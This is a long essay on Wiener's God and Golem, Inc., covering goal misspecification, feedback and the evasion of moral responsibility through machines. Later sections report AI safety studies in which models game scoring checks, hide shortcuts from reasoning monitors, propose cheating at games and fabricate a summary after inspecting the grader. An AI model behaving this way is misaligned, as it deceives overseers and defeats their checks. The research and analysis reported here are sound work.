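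Bakan was less careful about details. He says the word "God" hardly appears in the text, but Wiener uses it well over a dozen times in the first two chapters. He also says Wiener thinks of himself as a sorcerer who works through mathematics. Wiener does call automation magic, but his sorcerers are the gadget worshipers, and he defends his own research as curiosity. Bakan never mentions the gadget worshipers, though they would have been his best evidence for the fear of idolatry.

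The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wiener, Norbert* reports that *God and Golem, Inc.* influenced Frank Herbert's novel *Destination: Void* (1966), which borrows Wiener's terminology. In the novel, a spaceship's crew builds a conscious machine, which ends by demanding that they decide how to worship it.

### Later readings

More recent readers have usually discussed Wiener's gadget worshiper and neglected his argument about sorcery. Braiterman, in *Cybernetics (God and Golem)*, reads the book as an attempt to preserve the human element in arrangements of people and machines. *Moral Wisdom in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a popular essay in The Marginalian, presents Wiener as a prophet of AI ethics. It quotes his question about leaving decisions to "an inexorable magic or an inexorable machine" but omits his argument about sorcery, so "magic" looks like a rhetorical flourish.

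Ambrus considers magic, with its possible abuse of divine power, to be Wiener's main interest in religion. That is true of chapter V, but the first four chapters deal more with creation and the contest between creator and creature. Ambrus also suggests that cybernetics gains a power comparable to black magic by crossing the boundary between machines and living things. Wiener reported a similar accusation and rejected it. He found sin only in what some people did with the power they gained, not in crossing the boundary.

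The scholar of religion John Lardas Modern argues in *Bad Brains* (2022) that Wiener wanted cybernetics to rationalize religion. The first chapter of *God and Golem, Inc.* partly supports this. Wiener writes there that religion often resembles the closed front parlor of a New England farmhouse, with wax flowers under glass and a harmonium played only at weddings and funerals. He wanted to separate religion, which he called a serious matter, from this concern with respectability. But in chapter V he uses a religious doctrine to judge engineers.

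Modern also writes that the human use of human beings had gone from "a pious hope" to a "working technique". Wiener says this in his preface about the ideas of cybernetics, not their humane use. The difference matters because Wiener directed his charge of sorcery at people who already had working machines and were using them badly.

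## What do old tales about wishes say about giving goals to machines?

Wiener considers sorcery dangerous to the sorcerer as well as sinful. He compares it to a two-edged sword that will cut its owner sooner or later, and he finds the same warning in legends, myths and fiction. He retells three stories that he had also used in his 1960 article in *Science*. Both times he draws a single lesson from them, that magic is literal-minded and grants exactly what a person asks for, whatever he meant. But the stories describe three different dangers, and one of them does not involve literal-mindedness.

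### A jinni, a broom and a monkey's paw

In "The Fisherman and the Jinni", from the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman nets an earthen jar, breaks its seal and releases a jinni, an enormous spirit whom King Solomon had imprisoned for rebellion. The jinni had once planned to reward whoever freed him, but after centuries in the jar he decided to kill the person instead. The fisherman saves himself by saying he doubts that so large a being could have fitted into the jar, and the jinni climbs back in to prove it. Wiener ends his retelling with the jar back in the sea. In the *Arabian Nights*, the fisherman later lets the jinni out again in return for an oath, which the jinni keeps.

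This vain jinni is dangerous because he wants to kill the fisherman who freed him. The fisherman makes no wish that the jinni could take too literally. The story would suit a machine with hostile purposes, but Wiener thought a machine could do harm without a will of its own.

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," a sorcerer goes out and tells his young servant to fill the water tub. The boy remembers part of a spell and uses it to make a broom fetch the water. The broom works quickly and well, but when the tub overflows, the boy has forgotten the words to stop the broom. He nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener's retelling leaves out the boy's attempt to stop the broom by splitting it with an axe, after which both halves get up and carry water.

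Wiener blames the boy's laziness, which he also calls the true mother of invention. Wiener compares the first boy to another who tended a Thomas Newcomen steam engine and tied the valve string to a moving part, so that the engine worked its own valve. Both boys automated a dull job, but the engine boy knew how to undo what he had done, since he only had to untie the string.

In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a sergeant-major back from India shows an English family a dried paw that gives three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner's last wish was for death, and the sergeant-major will not describe his own wishes. The father wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where his son works comes to say that the machinery has killed the son. The company admits no responsibility but offers the family £200. The parents wish for their son back, and that night something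 knocks at the door. The father uses the last wish to send it away.

The father never said that he wanted the money only if his son stayed alive, because it never occurred to him that he had to. The second wish is meant to repair the first, but it leaves out what condition the son should be in when he returns.

A person could guard against these dangers by leaving the jar sealed, learning the words that stop the broom, or telling the paw what he would not give up for £200. Wiener's argument about machines mostly concerns the last two precautions and how they depend on each other.

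### Feedback that goes through people

In the 1960 article, Wiener explains that such disasters are also likely outside fiction, wherever two agents "essentially foreign to each other" work toward a common purpose that one has only partly explained to the other. People give incomplete instructions all the time, usually without harm, because they watch what happens. Someone who asks a gardener to cut back a hedge doesn't have to specify a height, because they can call out when it is low enough.

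Wiener says in *God and Golem, Inc.* that people usually get what they want by comparing each stage of the work with what they expected, so they can turn back before it is too late. In his words, "the feedback goes through us." Machines can take away this chance to turn back. In 1960 he was mainly worried about machines that act too quickly for anyone to step in. He wrote that an owner who cannot interrupt a machine had better be sure he has given it the purpose he really wants, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it." In 1964 he worried more about machines that nobody can inspect until they have finished.

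Wiener gives the example of a car that steers itself with photoelectric cells. He would hate to ride in its first trial unless it had a handle he could use to take over if the car headed for a tree. The handle would help only if he saw the tree in time. At 60 miles an hour a car travels 88 feet per second, so a passenger who needs a second and a half to notice the tree and grab the handle will travel 132 feet before he can begin to steer.

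The argument requires a goal to be complete only where nobody will be able to correct it. The more easily people can watch a machine and interrupt it, the more they can safely leave out of its instructions.

Wiener's other example in 1960 is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. If the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 80,000, it fully meets its goal, but after 180 days the owner has 3.6 million bottles he cannot sell.

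Wiener uses the factory to illustrate machines that outpace their owners, but the factory took six months to ruin its owner, which is slow. He could have seen the bottles piling up and stopped it on any morning. He was judging the factory by how many bottles it made, which didn't show whether anyone would buy them. So feedback can fail even with a slow machine and a working switch, if the owner watches the wrong figure.

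Feedback can also arrive too slowly. Wiener applied this to his own profession at the end of the 1960 article. Science develops over such long periods that one scientist sees only a small part of it and may never learn whether his work served the ends he cared about. Since the scientist cannot wait for the results, Wiener said, he has to imagine as fully as possible where the use of new powers may lead. Wiener did not accept that it is always better to hurry ahead with these powers.

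The designer of an automatic machine has a similar problem. Someone who does a job himself can plan part of the way, see what difficulties arise, and plan again. Wiener says that the designer of a goal-seeking machine must instead foresee every step. This is why he expected automation to demand more thought from people.

### A war won on points

Wiener's most serious example is nuclear war. In 1960 he thought it quite possible that learning machines would help decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and in the book he says he knows of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States, Russia or both were considering this. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime anyway. It would have to practice on a war game and would learn to win by the game's rules.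 If the rules left out national survival, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" even if the nation were destroyed.

Suppose the machine has two plans. Plan A scores 90 points but destroys the machine's side, while Plan B scores 70 and spares it. The machine's choice depends on how someone has written that side's survival into the goal.

| Goal | Plan A | Plan B | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
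| Points only | 90 | 70 | A |
| Points, plus 15 for survival | 90 | 85 | A |
| Points, plus 30 for survival | 90 | 100 | B |
| Points, but only if its own side survives | Ruled out | 70 | B |

The second row shows that mentioning survival is not enough, because a machine that treats survival as just another source of points will give it up for a large enough gain elsewhere. The machine still chooses plan A if the bonus for survival is less than 20, and even with a bonus of 30, a plan that scored 101 and destroyed its own side would beat plan B.

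Making survival an absolute requirement rules out all such bargains, but then somebody has to define survival. If it means the government survives, the machine may find a plan C that scores 85 by keeping the cabinet alive in a bunker while most of the population dies. If the programmers add a condition about the population, the machine may choose a plan D, which scores 80, saves the people and poisons their farmland. Each condition rules out plans whose faults somebody has thought of. The machine still takes the highest-scoring plan that remains, even if it gains a single point by sacrificing something nobody put on the list. The programmers cannot tell from the list whether it is complete.

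A better planner makes this problem worse. Suppose that one plan in a thousand has a fault nobody has ruled out and also scores higher than every sound plan. Someone who considers ten plans at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding one. A machine that considers 5,000 has a chance of more than 99 percent, and it will choose a faulty plan because it picks the highest score. Wiener makes the same point when he says that people's inadequate view of their own purposes did little harm while they lacked the technical means to carry them out thoroughly, so that "human impotence has hitherto shielded us" from the consequences of human folly.

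The rules of the game can also be wrong about the world. Wiener repeats a saying that good generals fight the last war and bad ones the war before that. Nobody was an expert in nuclear war, because there had never been one in which both sides used the weapons. People could only guess at the hunger, disease and demoralization that would follow. Plan B has the same problem, because it spares its own side only according to the game's estimate of the damage. A machine with a perfectly worded goal could still destroy the country it was told to save.

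A goal that serves people well can also stop doing so when conditions change. Wiener says that when hunger was the great threat, producing more food was a safe goal, and when many infants died, it made sense to tell people to be fruitful and multiply. He compares such a threat to gravity, which always pulls the same way and which the body is built to resist. Without gravity, as in a spacecraft, a traveler needs handles to hold on to. By the 1960s Wiener considered overpopulation the most serious danger facing mankind. Birth rates have since fallen so far that many governments now worry about the opposite. This supports his general point that goals can become outdated better than it supports his example.

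His other case is the wish to abolish old age, which some doctors discussed over dinner. They thought medicine might one day postpone death indefinitely. Wiener found this terrifying, because mankind could not long survive if everyone lived indefinitely, so doctors would have to decide when almost every patient died. He thought hardly anyone had considered the consequences of a wish that sounds so obviously good.

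### What failsafe devices miss

Engineers addressed some of these worries with failsafe devices, which make sure that when a machine fails, it fails harmlessly. A pump that breaks down, for example, should empty itself rather than explode under pressure. Wiener considered such devices legitimate, useful and perhaps necessary against a particular danger that people understood, but he denied that they were sufficient. An engineer has to know about a danger to design for it, and dangers to the whole human race "do not bear a label on their face." He thought that only a careful study of society would reveal some of them before it was too late.

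Failsafe devices have a further problem, which Wiener doesn't mention. They act when a machine breaks down, but the bottle factory and the war machine do what their owners programmed them to do, so a failsafe device would find no malfunction.

The handle in the car is a different kind of safeguard. Its designer does not have to predict trees, because the passenger can use it to avoid anything he sees. So Wiener's argument applies only to safety devices that work from a list of known failures. General controls, such as handles and switches, can deal with surprises, as long as somebody is watching and understands what he sees.

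AI companies still have trouble with dangers that nobody has listed. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not revealed such severe misalignment, which is behavior that conflicts with what the developers want. It has since added tests for that behavior, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits. These tests should catch the same problem if it happens again, but Anthropic says it is still difficult to identify the most worrying behavior before release.

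### From the monkey's paw to King Midas

Later writers have mostly kept Wiener's argument but told different stories. In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a man who asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building. The machine blows up the building, which throws her clear. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless the machine shares all the values the man would use to judge the result. These values play the same role as the list of conditions in the war game, but Yudkowsky added that nobody could write the whole list out.

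The computer scientist Stuart Russell prefers the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Russell quotes Wiener's warning about purposes in *Human Compatible* (2019) and calls the danger the King Midas problem. In Jacobs's story, the harm comes from how the paw grants a harmless wish for £200, whereas Midas's wish was itself harmful because it was far too broad. Midas discovered his mistake at the next meal, and in Ovid's version the god let him wash the gift away in a river. Wiener feared that the owners of machines would not get that second chance.

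In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

Russell's remedy is to make machines uncertain about what people want and have them learn it from what people do, instead of giving them a fixed goal. In a 2017 paper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell worked out why such a machine might let its owner switch it off. Suppose it assigns a 60 percent chance to its plan bringing the owner a benefit of 10, and a 40 percent chance to the plan causing a harm of 10. If it acts at once, the expected benefit is 6 − 4 = 2. If it checks with its owner first, and the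 owner stops it whenever the plan is harmful, the expected benefit is 6. A machine that was certain of its goal would gain nothing by checking.

This returns people to the feedback loop, which Wiener would have liked, but the owner has to know the answer. If he judges wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, the expected value is only 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. If he is wrong more than 40 percent of the time, the machine would do better to act without asking. Owners are most likely to make such mistakes with the machines that worried Wiener, those too fast to follow or too closed to inspect.

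### Badly specified goals in 2025 and 2026

Dragan later moved to Google, which has had its own case of a goal backfiring like a wish on the monkey's paw. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts 61% less but kept taking them, and the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

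The result looks worse because signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also became 26% more common during the training, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

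Google wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the penalty it applied by mistake made the model mention them less often. This happened in a small run that was not part of any released model. The model could learn only from the penalty it received, not from the one Google meant to apply. The mistake was also harder to discover because developers read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing. Wiener treated the wrong goal and the closed machine as two problems, but in this case the wrong goal made the machine harder to inspect.

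In another respect machines have turned out worse than Wiener expected. He wrote that a machine told to win would pursue only victory "according to the rules". He took the rules for granted because a program like Samuel's considered only legal moves. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, asked three language models what they would do in a game of ticktacktoe that they had almost no chance of winning fairly. They proposed to cheat in 0 to 6% of their answers, depending on the model, when the instructions simply told them to win, and in 28 to 62% when the instructions said that they would do anything to succeed. When the instructions told them never to consider a losing move, they avoided losing by quitting the game in more than half of their answers.

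The models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and the experiment recorded only the models' descriptions of what they would do. It also did not compare them with people, and a human player told that he would do anything to succeed might well take that as permission to cheat.

Wiener's war game also has a close modern parallel. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The taboo against nuclear weapons did not hold the models back, although full strategic attacks were rare. They sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever accommodated the other side or withdrew, even under acute pressure.

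Whether a game had a deadline made a large difference. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Payne also describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. A war planner who added a deadline to make the game more realistic might not expect it to change the model's willingness to use nuclear weapons. Still, nobody dies in a simulation, and a model that treats one as a game isn't necessarily making a mistake. The results are better evidence of how such models play war games than of what they would advise in a war, but Wiener feared that someone would use war games to make decisions about a real war.

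### Do machines still take people literally?

An obvious objection is that current models understand what people mean. They have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including "The Monkey's Paw". Someone who asks a chatbot how to raise £200 does not have to specify that his son must not die as a result. If so, Wiener's comparison with magic that grants wishes literally is a poor description of these machines, and the remedy of listing every condition in advance is out of date.

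The ticktacktoe experiment gives this some support. The models hardly ever proposed to cheat when the instructions only told them to win, although nobody had forbidden it. They seem to have assumed themselves that they should win without cheating.

But a machine can understand what people want and do something else. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave leading models, mostly from 2025, eight kinds of task in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. All of the models did so at least some of the time in most of the tasks. One task was to summarize several articles, but one of the files was empty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed this, looked at how a program would grade its work, found that the program checked only the format, and made up a summary of the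 missing article.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, asked to summarize an article from an empty file, knew that the article was missing and invented a summary anyway. A literal-minded servant would have had trouble with that task, so the model was more like an employee who games a bonus scheme than the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice." Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicitly telling models not to exploit a particular feature of the task substantially reduced this behavior but did not end it. This suggests that misunderstanding is not the whole problem, since a clear instruction should have solved that.

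Their other results suggest where this behavior comes from. They compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, rewarding it for successful reasoning, mostly on mathematics and programming problems. The extra training raised the rate of unintended behavior by 32% to 170%. On average, the increase was much larger in programming tasks than in others, which fits the idea that the models learned the behavior from similar tasks in training. Giving a model more time to reason also made it slightly more likely to behave this way.

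Training is still literal-minded. The program that calculates a model's score only applies a check, which may not capture what the developers wanted. If a made-up summary passes the check, the program rewards it, and the model becomes more likely to produce another. The finished model may interpret people's requests very well and still have habits it acquired from this scoring. Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine therefore applies to the developers who design the scoring, even if the person who later uses the machine can phrase requests loosely.

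Those developers have the same trouble as the programmers of the war game. Anthropic says it is fixing or removing training tasks that reward misaligned behavior, but it has to find those tasks first. It also says that reducing such behavior in training becomes harder as models advance.

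## Can people hand moral responsibility to a machine?

The owner of the bottle factory wanted a good result but made an honest mistake in the goal he gave his machine. Wiener suspected that other people would hand over decisions for a worse reason. In chapter V of *God and Golem, Inc.*, he writes that gadget worshipers are moved by admiration for machines, but also by "the desire to avoid the personal responsibility for a dangerous or disastrous decision". They may place the responsibility on chance, on superiors whose policies they cannot question, or on a machine that they cannot fully understand but presume to be objective.

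People can use a machine as an excuse only if they don't understand how it works and believe it is impartial. If they understood it, they could see the choices its designers had made, such as what to count as a victory, and would have to defend them. They also couldn't cite the machine as an authority if they thought it was biased.

### Lots, orders and blank cartridges

Wiener gives five examples, only one of which could involve a machine. He begins with shipwrecked castaways who draw lots to decide which of them the others will eat first. The lots hide the castaways' earlier decision to kill someone. In 1821, after a whale had sunk their ship, the *Essex*, four starving men in a small boat decided to kill one of their group and drew lots to choose the victim. Owen Coffin, a teenager, lost. His friend Charles Ramsdell lost a second draw and had to shoot him.

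Drawing lots is Wiener's weakest example, because it is also fair. If somebody must die, giving everyone an equal chance is better than letting the strongest choose. In 1884 two English sailors killed a sick cabin boy without drawing lots, and a court convicted them of murder. Castaways who openly agree to a lottery evade responsibility only if they later blame the lot for the death.

Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, told a court in Jerusalem in 1961 that he had only followed orders. A subordinate who offers this defense leaves out how much he decided for himself. Israel's Supreme Court concluded that Eichmann had in effect been his own superior in Jewish affairs. But Wiener's point would also apply to an official with much less power. An order may explain why he acted, but he still had to decide whether to obey it. The order does not excuse him,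 although a death threat may if that is why he obeyed.

Some of the riflemen in a firing squad may receive blank cartridges. With five rifles and one blank, each man has a one-in-five chance of having fired the blank, and he can tell himself that he did. The blank hides whose bullets hit the prisoner, but all five men took aim and fired, expecting him to die. Firing as a group doesn't divide the responsibility among them either. If it did, a state could make an execution nearly blameless by using a hundred riflemen.

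Wiener then predicts that the official who pushes the button in the next atomic war, which he expects to be the last, will "unquestionably" soothe his conscience in the same way. He doesn't say whether the official will blame his superiors or a machine. Either excuse would hide decisions that people made years earlier about what counts as an attack and how much evidence is enough. "Unquestionably" was too strong, though. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, could have just passed the report on, but he judged it to be a false alarm and told his superiors so.

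Wiener's last example, which he calls an old trick in magic, is a vow to sacrifice the first living creature one meets after returning safely from danger. He names no story, but Jephthah's in the Book of Judges fits. Before a battle, Jephthah promises God whatever comes out of his house to meet him, and his only child comes out dancing. He tells her that he cannot take back his word. The vow makes it easy to overlook that he chose the rule when he could have chosen a different one. Of the five examples, this is the most like a computer program, because Jephthah decides what he will do before he knows whom it will harm, and then treats the result as beyond his control.

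The rabbis held Jephthah responsible. In one commentary, the priest Phinehas could have released him from his vow, but each man thought it beneath him to go to the other, and God punished them both for the death of Jephthah's daughter.

### The warning of 1954 and the last interview

Wiener had given a similar warning ten years earlier, in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", by which he meant knowing what their purposes should be. He described a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano because he was interested in the mechanism, not the music. Wiener thought people like this would accept a machine's decisions without asking much about the principles behind them. He warned that anyone who throws his responsibility onto a machine throws it to the winds, and will "find it coming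 back seated on the whirlwind".

Wiener meant his warning about handing responsibility to a machine to apply whether or not the machine could learn. In 1954 he described only machines that cannot learn as literal-minded, like the monkey's paw. He compared a learning machine to the jinni, because nothing obliges it to make the decisions its owner would have made or would accept. By 1964 he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. His warning holds in either case, because the owner still cannot count on an acceptable decision.

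The image of the whirlwind suggests that harm will come back to the person who gave up the decision. Blame may come back to him as well, but he can be to blame without being harmed. A general in a deep shelter might survive a war he had let a machine start, and he would be just as responsible for it. The stories of sorcerers who come to harm have the same drawback. They make delegation look imprudent, but Wiener's moral claim would hold even if the delegator never suffered.

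Wiener thought a machine could be made of people. When a bureau, large laboratory, army or corporation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", he wrote, it makes little difference that its parts are flesh and blood. This explains why he could move so easily, in 1964, from Eichmann's superiors to a mechanical device. It also creates a difficulty, because if a clerk really were a cog, nobody could blame him. Wiener says that such an organization does not use people "in their full right as responsible human beings". He presumably meant that it wrongs them by ignoring their responsibility, not that it takes the responsibility away.

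In February 1964 Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that people would be in trouble if they let the machine decide even how they should use it, out of worship or an unwillingness to make decisions, "whether you call it laziness or cowardice". A lazy person wants to avoid the work of deciding, while a coward wants to avoid the blame. A lazy manager might let a computer choose the office stationery. A cowardly one would make that choice himself, since it carries little blame, but let the computer choose whom to dismiss.

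Wiener thought people used computers intelligently in only 10 percent of cases, and that they often used one to buy intelligence they did not have. When an interviewer asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, he said, "If we let them," and added that they obviously would not do so unless people set things up that way.

### The argument step by step

Wiener states his conclusion more often than he argues for it, but the passages fit together into an argument:

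1. An official can either make a dangerous decision himself or let a machine make it.
2. If he lets the machine make it, he commits himself to its answer before he knows what the answer will be.
3. He knows that he does not fully understand the machine, and that a wrong answer could be disastrous.
4. A person is morally responsible for a choice he makes freely, knowing the risk.
5. He does not lose that responsibility because chance, another person or a machine completes what he began.
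6. Therefore the official is responsible for what the machine's decision brings about.

The five examples matter most for step 5. If a machine is like a lottery, it cannot be responsible for anything, so it cannot take over the official's responsibility. If it is more like a superior or an intelligent slave, it might be responsible too, but that would not release him, just as someone who hires a killer is guilty of murder along with the killer. The official remains responsible in either case, so Wiener does not have to settle whether a machine could be a moral agent.

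The other steps don't fully support step 6. They show that the official is responsible for giving the machine the decision and for the risk he knowingly took. If the machine then causes harm that nobody could have expected, he may not be responsible for that harm. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap in such cases.

Step 1 also leaves out many of the people who work with machines. A clerk who must carry out whatever the computer prints may have no real choice. An institution may depend so heavily on an old system that nobody there can abandon it, even if the people who wrote it no longer understand it. In such cases the argument applies instead to whoever introduced the system, and to anyone who once could have replaced it.

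The ignorance in step 3 is not always a fault. Doctors rely on blood tests without knowing how the laboratory's analyzer works, and they are usually right to. Suppose an official judges 1,000 cases and gets 10 wrong, while a well-tested machine would get 1 wrong. Handing over the decisions would be responsible, and he might deserve praise for it, because keeping them would cause nine extra errors. He would still have to answer for the choice, but he could justify it with the machine's record. The man Wiener describes has no such record, and nobody could have had one for nuclear war. He only presumes that the machine is objective.

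### Does Wiener accuse the makers?

In his passage on avoiding responsibility, Wiener accuses people who use machines. The gadget worshiper may be an engineer, but Wiener describes him mostly as a master with subordinates, and the man who pushes the button is an official. Wiener had worried about the same kind of people in 1954, when he discussed the Dominican friar Père Dubarle's review of *Cybernetics*. Dubarle had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would collect facts about production, markets and public opinion and work out the best policy. Wiener thought such a machine far too crude to seize power. He feared that a person or a group would use it to control everyone else, or would govern by methods so indifferent to people that a machine might have designed them.

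Readers who take the book as a warning to everyone who makes such machines are therefore partly inferring that. In chapter II, Wiener says that an inventor who builds a game-playing machine has "arrogated to himself the function of a limited creator", but he is asking there whether a creator can lose to his creature, not whether he is to blame for what it does. In chapter V, he warns that the penalties for errors of foresight in designing automatic machines will grow enormously, but he doesn't say who will bear them.

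The best support comes from the 1954 book, where Wiener writes that a man with a sense of tragedy will not calmly transfer his choice of good and evil to "the machine made in his own image" unless he continues to accept full responsibility for that choice. The phrase suggests that the man made the machine. In an introduction to the same book, Heims describes a disagreement between Wiener and his old teacher Hardy. Hardy had written in 1940 that real mathematics has no effect on war, so a real mathematician has a clear conscience. Wiener called this "pure escapism" and thought that a capable mathematician was likely to change society, however innocent his motives.

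So Wiener did hold makers responsible, himself included, but for a different failing from that of the official with the button. Like Hardy's mathematician, a maker can refuse to consider what other people will do with his work, whereas the official refuses to admit that a decision is his own. A company that both builds and runs a machine can be guilty of both.

### Johnson and Kobler, and *Fortune*'s reply

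The electrical engineer David Johnson and the psychologist Arthur Kobler, both at the University of Washington, took up Wiener's worry before the book appeared. In *The Man-Computer Relationship*, published in *Science*, Johnson and Kobler (1962) begin with Wiener's warning about a war won on points and say what people must do to prove him wrong. They had reason to think the matter urgent, because the president of the National Machine Accountants Association had recently predicted that machines would soon make 80 to 90 percent of the executive decisions in American industry.

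Johnson and Kobler thought that people were already giving computers responsibilities that people handle better. They traced this to the unease of people who cannot say exactly how they do a task and are not sure they do it well. Such people would like a neat solution, and a partial one from a computer makes them feel closer to the right answer than their own would. The "aura of respectability" around a computer's output also tempts people to accept it without question. Johnson and Kobler wrote, in a phrase that Burck quotes, that the computer strengthens a "current tendency of men to give up individual identity and escape from responsibility". In one example, a computer plots a highway's route from physical measurements, without accounting for how ugly the result will be.

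An uneasy person is not necessarily a coward, since he may sincerely believe that the computer's answer is better than his own. He might change his mind if someone showed him what the computer had left out, whereas a person who wanted to avoid blame would prefer not to be shown. Johnson and Kobler therefore account for more people than Wiener does, and accuse them of a lesser fault.

In *Fortune* in October 1964, Burck called their case one-sided and based on supposition instead of experience. Some computer specialists complained that Johnson and Kobler must think computer owners were vastly stupid or bent on destroying themselves. Burck conceded that only fools would ignore the warnings, but he thought that writing a program forces people to state a problem so thoroughly that they can hardly miss what the program lacks. His main argument was that businesses owned most computers, and nothing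 would make a company more vulnerable to smart competitors than to "abdicate responsibility" to a machine's neat judgments.

This is a good argument when a company loses money from its own bad decisions. A shop whose computer orders the wrong goods will lose customers to one whose manager checks the orders. But a highway department has no competitors, so the people who live beside an ugly road cannot switch to another one. An army has rivals, but it may not find out that its machine is wrong until a war has begun.

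A decision can also be bad for customers and good for the company. After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers on German domestic flights noticed that Lufthansa's fares had risen sharply. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) describes how Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, which it said had responded to higher demand. The president of Germany's cartel office replied that companies cannot hide behind algorithms. Lufthansa had little to fear from competition, because Air Berlin had been its biggest competitor on those routes.

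### Arendt, Anders and the man at the button

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on Eichmann's trial for *The New Yorker* in early 1963, a few months before Wiener signed his preface. Wiener does not mention her when he brings up Eichmann, so there is no sign he took the example from her, but their arguments are close. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), Arendt wrote that bureaucracy tends to turn people into cogs, much as Wiener had in 1954. In an essay the next year on personal responsibility under dictatorship, she said that if a defendant calls himself a cog, the court should ask why he became one and remained one. Like Wiener, she asked about the earlier choice that made the act possible. But Arendt was discussing organizations of people, so the parallel is with Wiener's machines of flesh and blood, not his computers.

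The philosopher Günther Anders, who had once been married to Arendt, wrote about computers directly. Political Theology's *technological totalitarianism* quotes his remark that computers "now whirr and hum and assume responsibility", which is very close to Wiener's complaint. Anders's main example came from the Korean War. According to Political Theology's *on the soul and its discontents*, he held that General Douglas MacArthur had lost his strategic decisions to an "electronic brain", which could calculate only with the data people could feed it. This account is doubtful. President Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 for publicly opposing his policy, and the usual accounts of the dismissal do not involve a computer.

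Anders and Wiener disagreed about whether the person who presses the button understands what he is doing. From 1959 to 1961 Anders exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, the American pilot who had given the go-ahead signal for the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders saw in him a new kind of person, guilty without guilt, who had helped destroy a city by doing a routine job. He thought technology had left people unable to picture what they did by pressing a button. Wiener expected the official in the next war to know quite well what he was doing and to look for an excuse. On Wiener's view such people need courage, whereas on Anders's they need help imagining the results of what they do.

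The French sociologist Jacques Ellul suggested a third possibility, that evading responsibility serves the system as well as the individual. In a book first published in 1954, which Hong quotes, Ellul wrote that people and technique combine happily "only if man has no responsibility". An organization that wants its machines to run without interruption has no reason to encourage operators to stop and ask whether their work is right.

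### Do people cheat more through a machine?

Experiments can show whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of such experiments discussed here, which used a game where participants could earn more by lying. Participants saw ten rolls of a die, which added up to 35, and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

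In the first study, with 597 people, some participants reported the rolls themselves and the others had to let a simple program do it. Those using the program instructed it by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of examples for it to learn from, or setting a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to use the program. The results were almost the same in both studies.

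| Who reported the rolls | What a participant did to cheat | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported false numbers | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Wrote the false numbers into the rules | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose examples with false reports | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Turned the dial away from accuracy | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more when they did not have to spell out the lie. People who choose examples or turn a dial leave the program to fill in the details, so they can more easily deny having asked for anything dishonest. The researchers had not expected honesty to fall so far with written rules, and deniability does not explain that result, because those participants did have to spell out the lie. Perhaps writing a false rule once is easier than lying repeatedly.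 Eight of the ten rolls were below 6, so someone who wanted the full 60 cents without the program had to lie eight times.

The 15 percent figure is close to what random choice would produce. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who set it at random would have had about a 14 percent chance of being classified as honest. However, Köbis and colleagues also analyzed the numbers reported, which does not depend on how they classified the settings, and their main findings held.

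They then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked the machine to cheat more than the human. In a similar experiment about taxes, where the tax went to the Red Cross, people did ask the machine to cheat slightly more. On average they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%.

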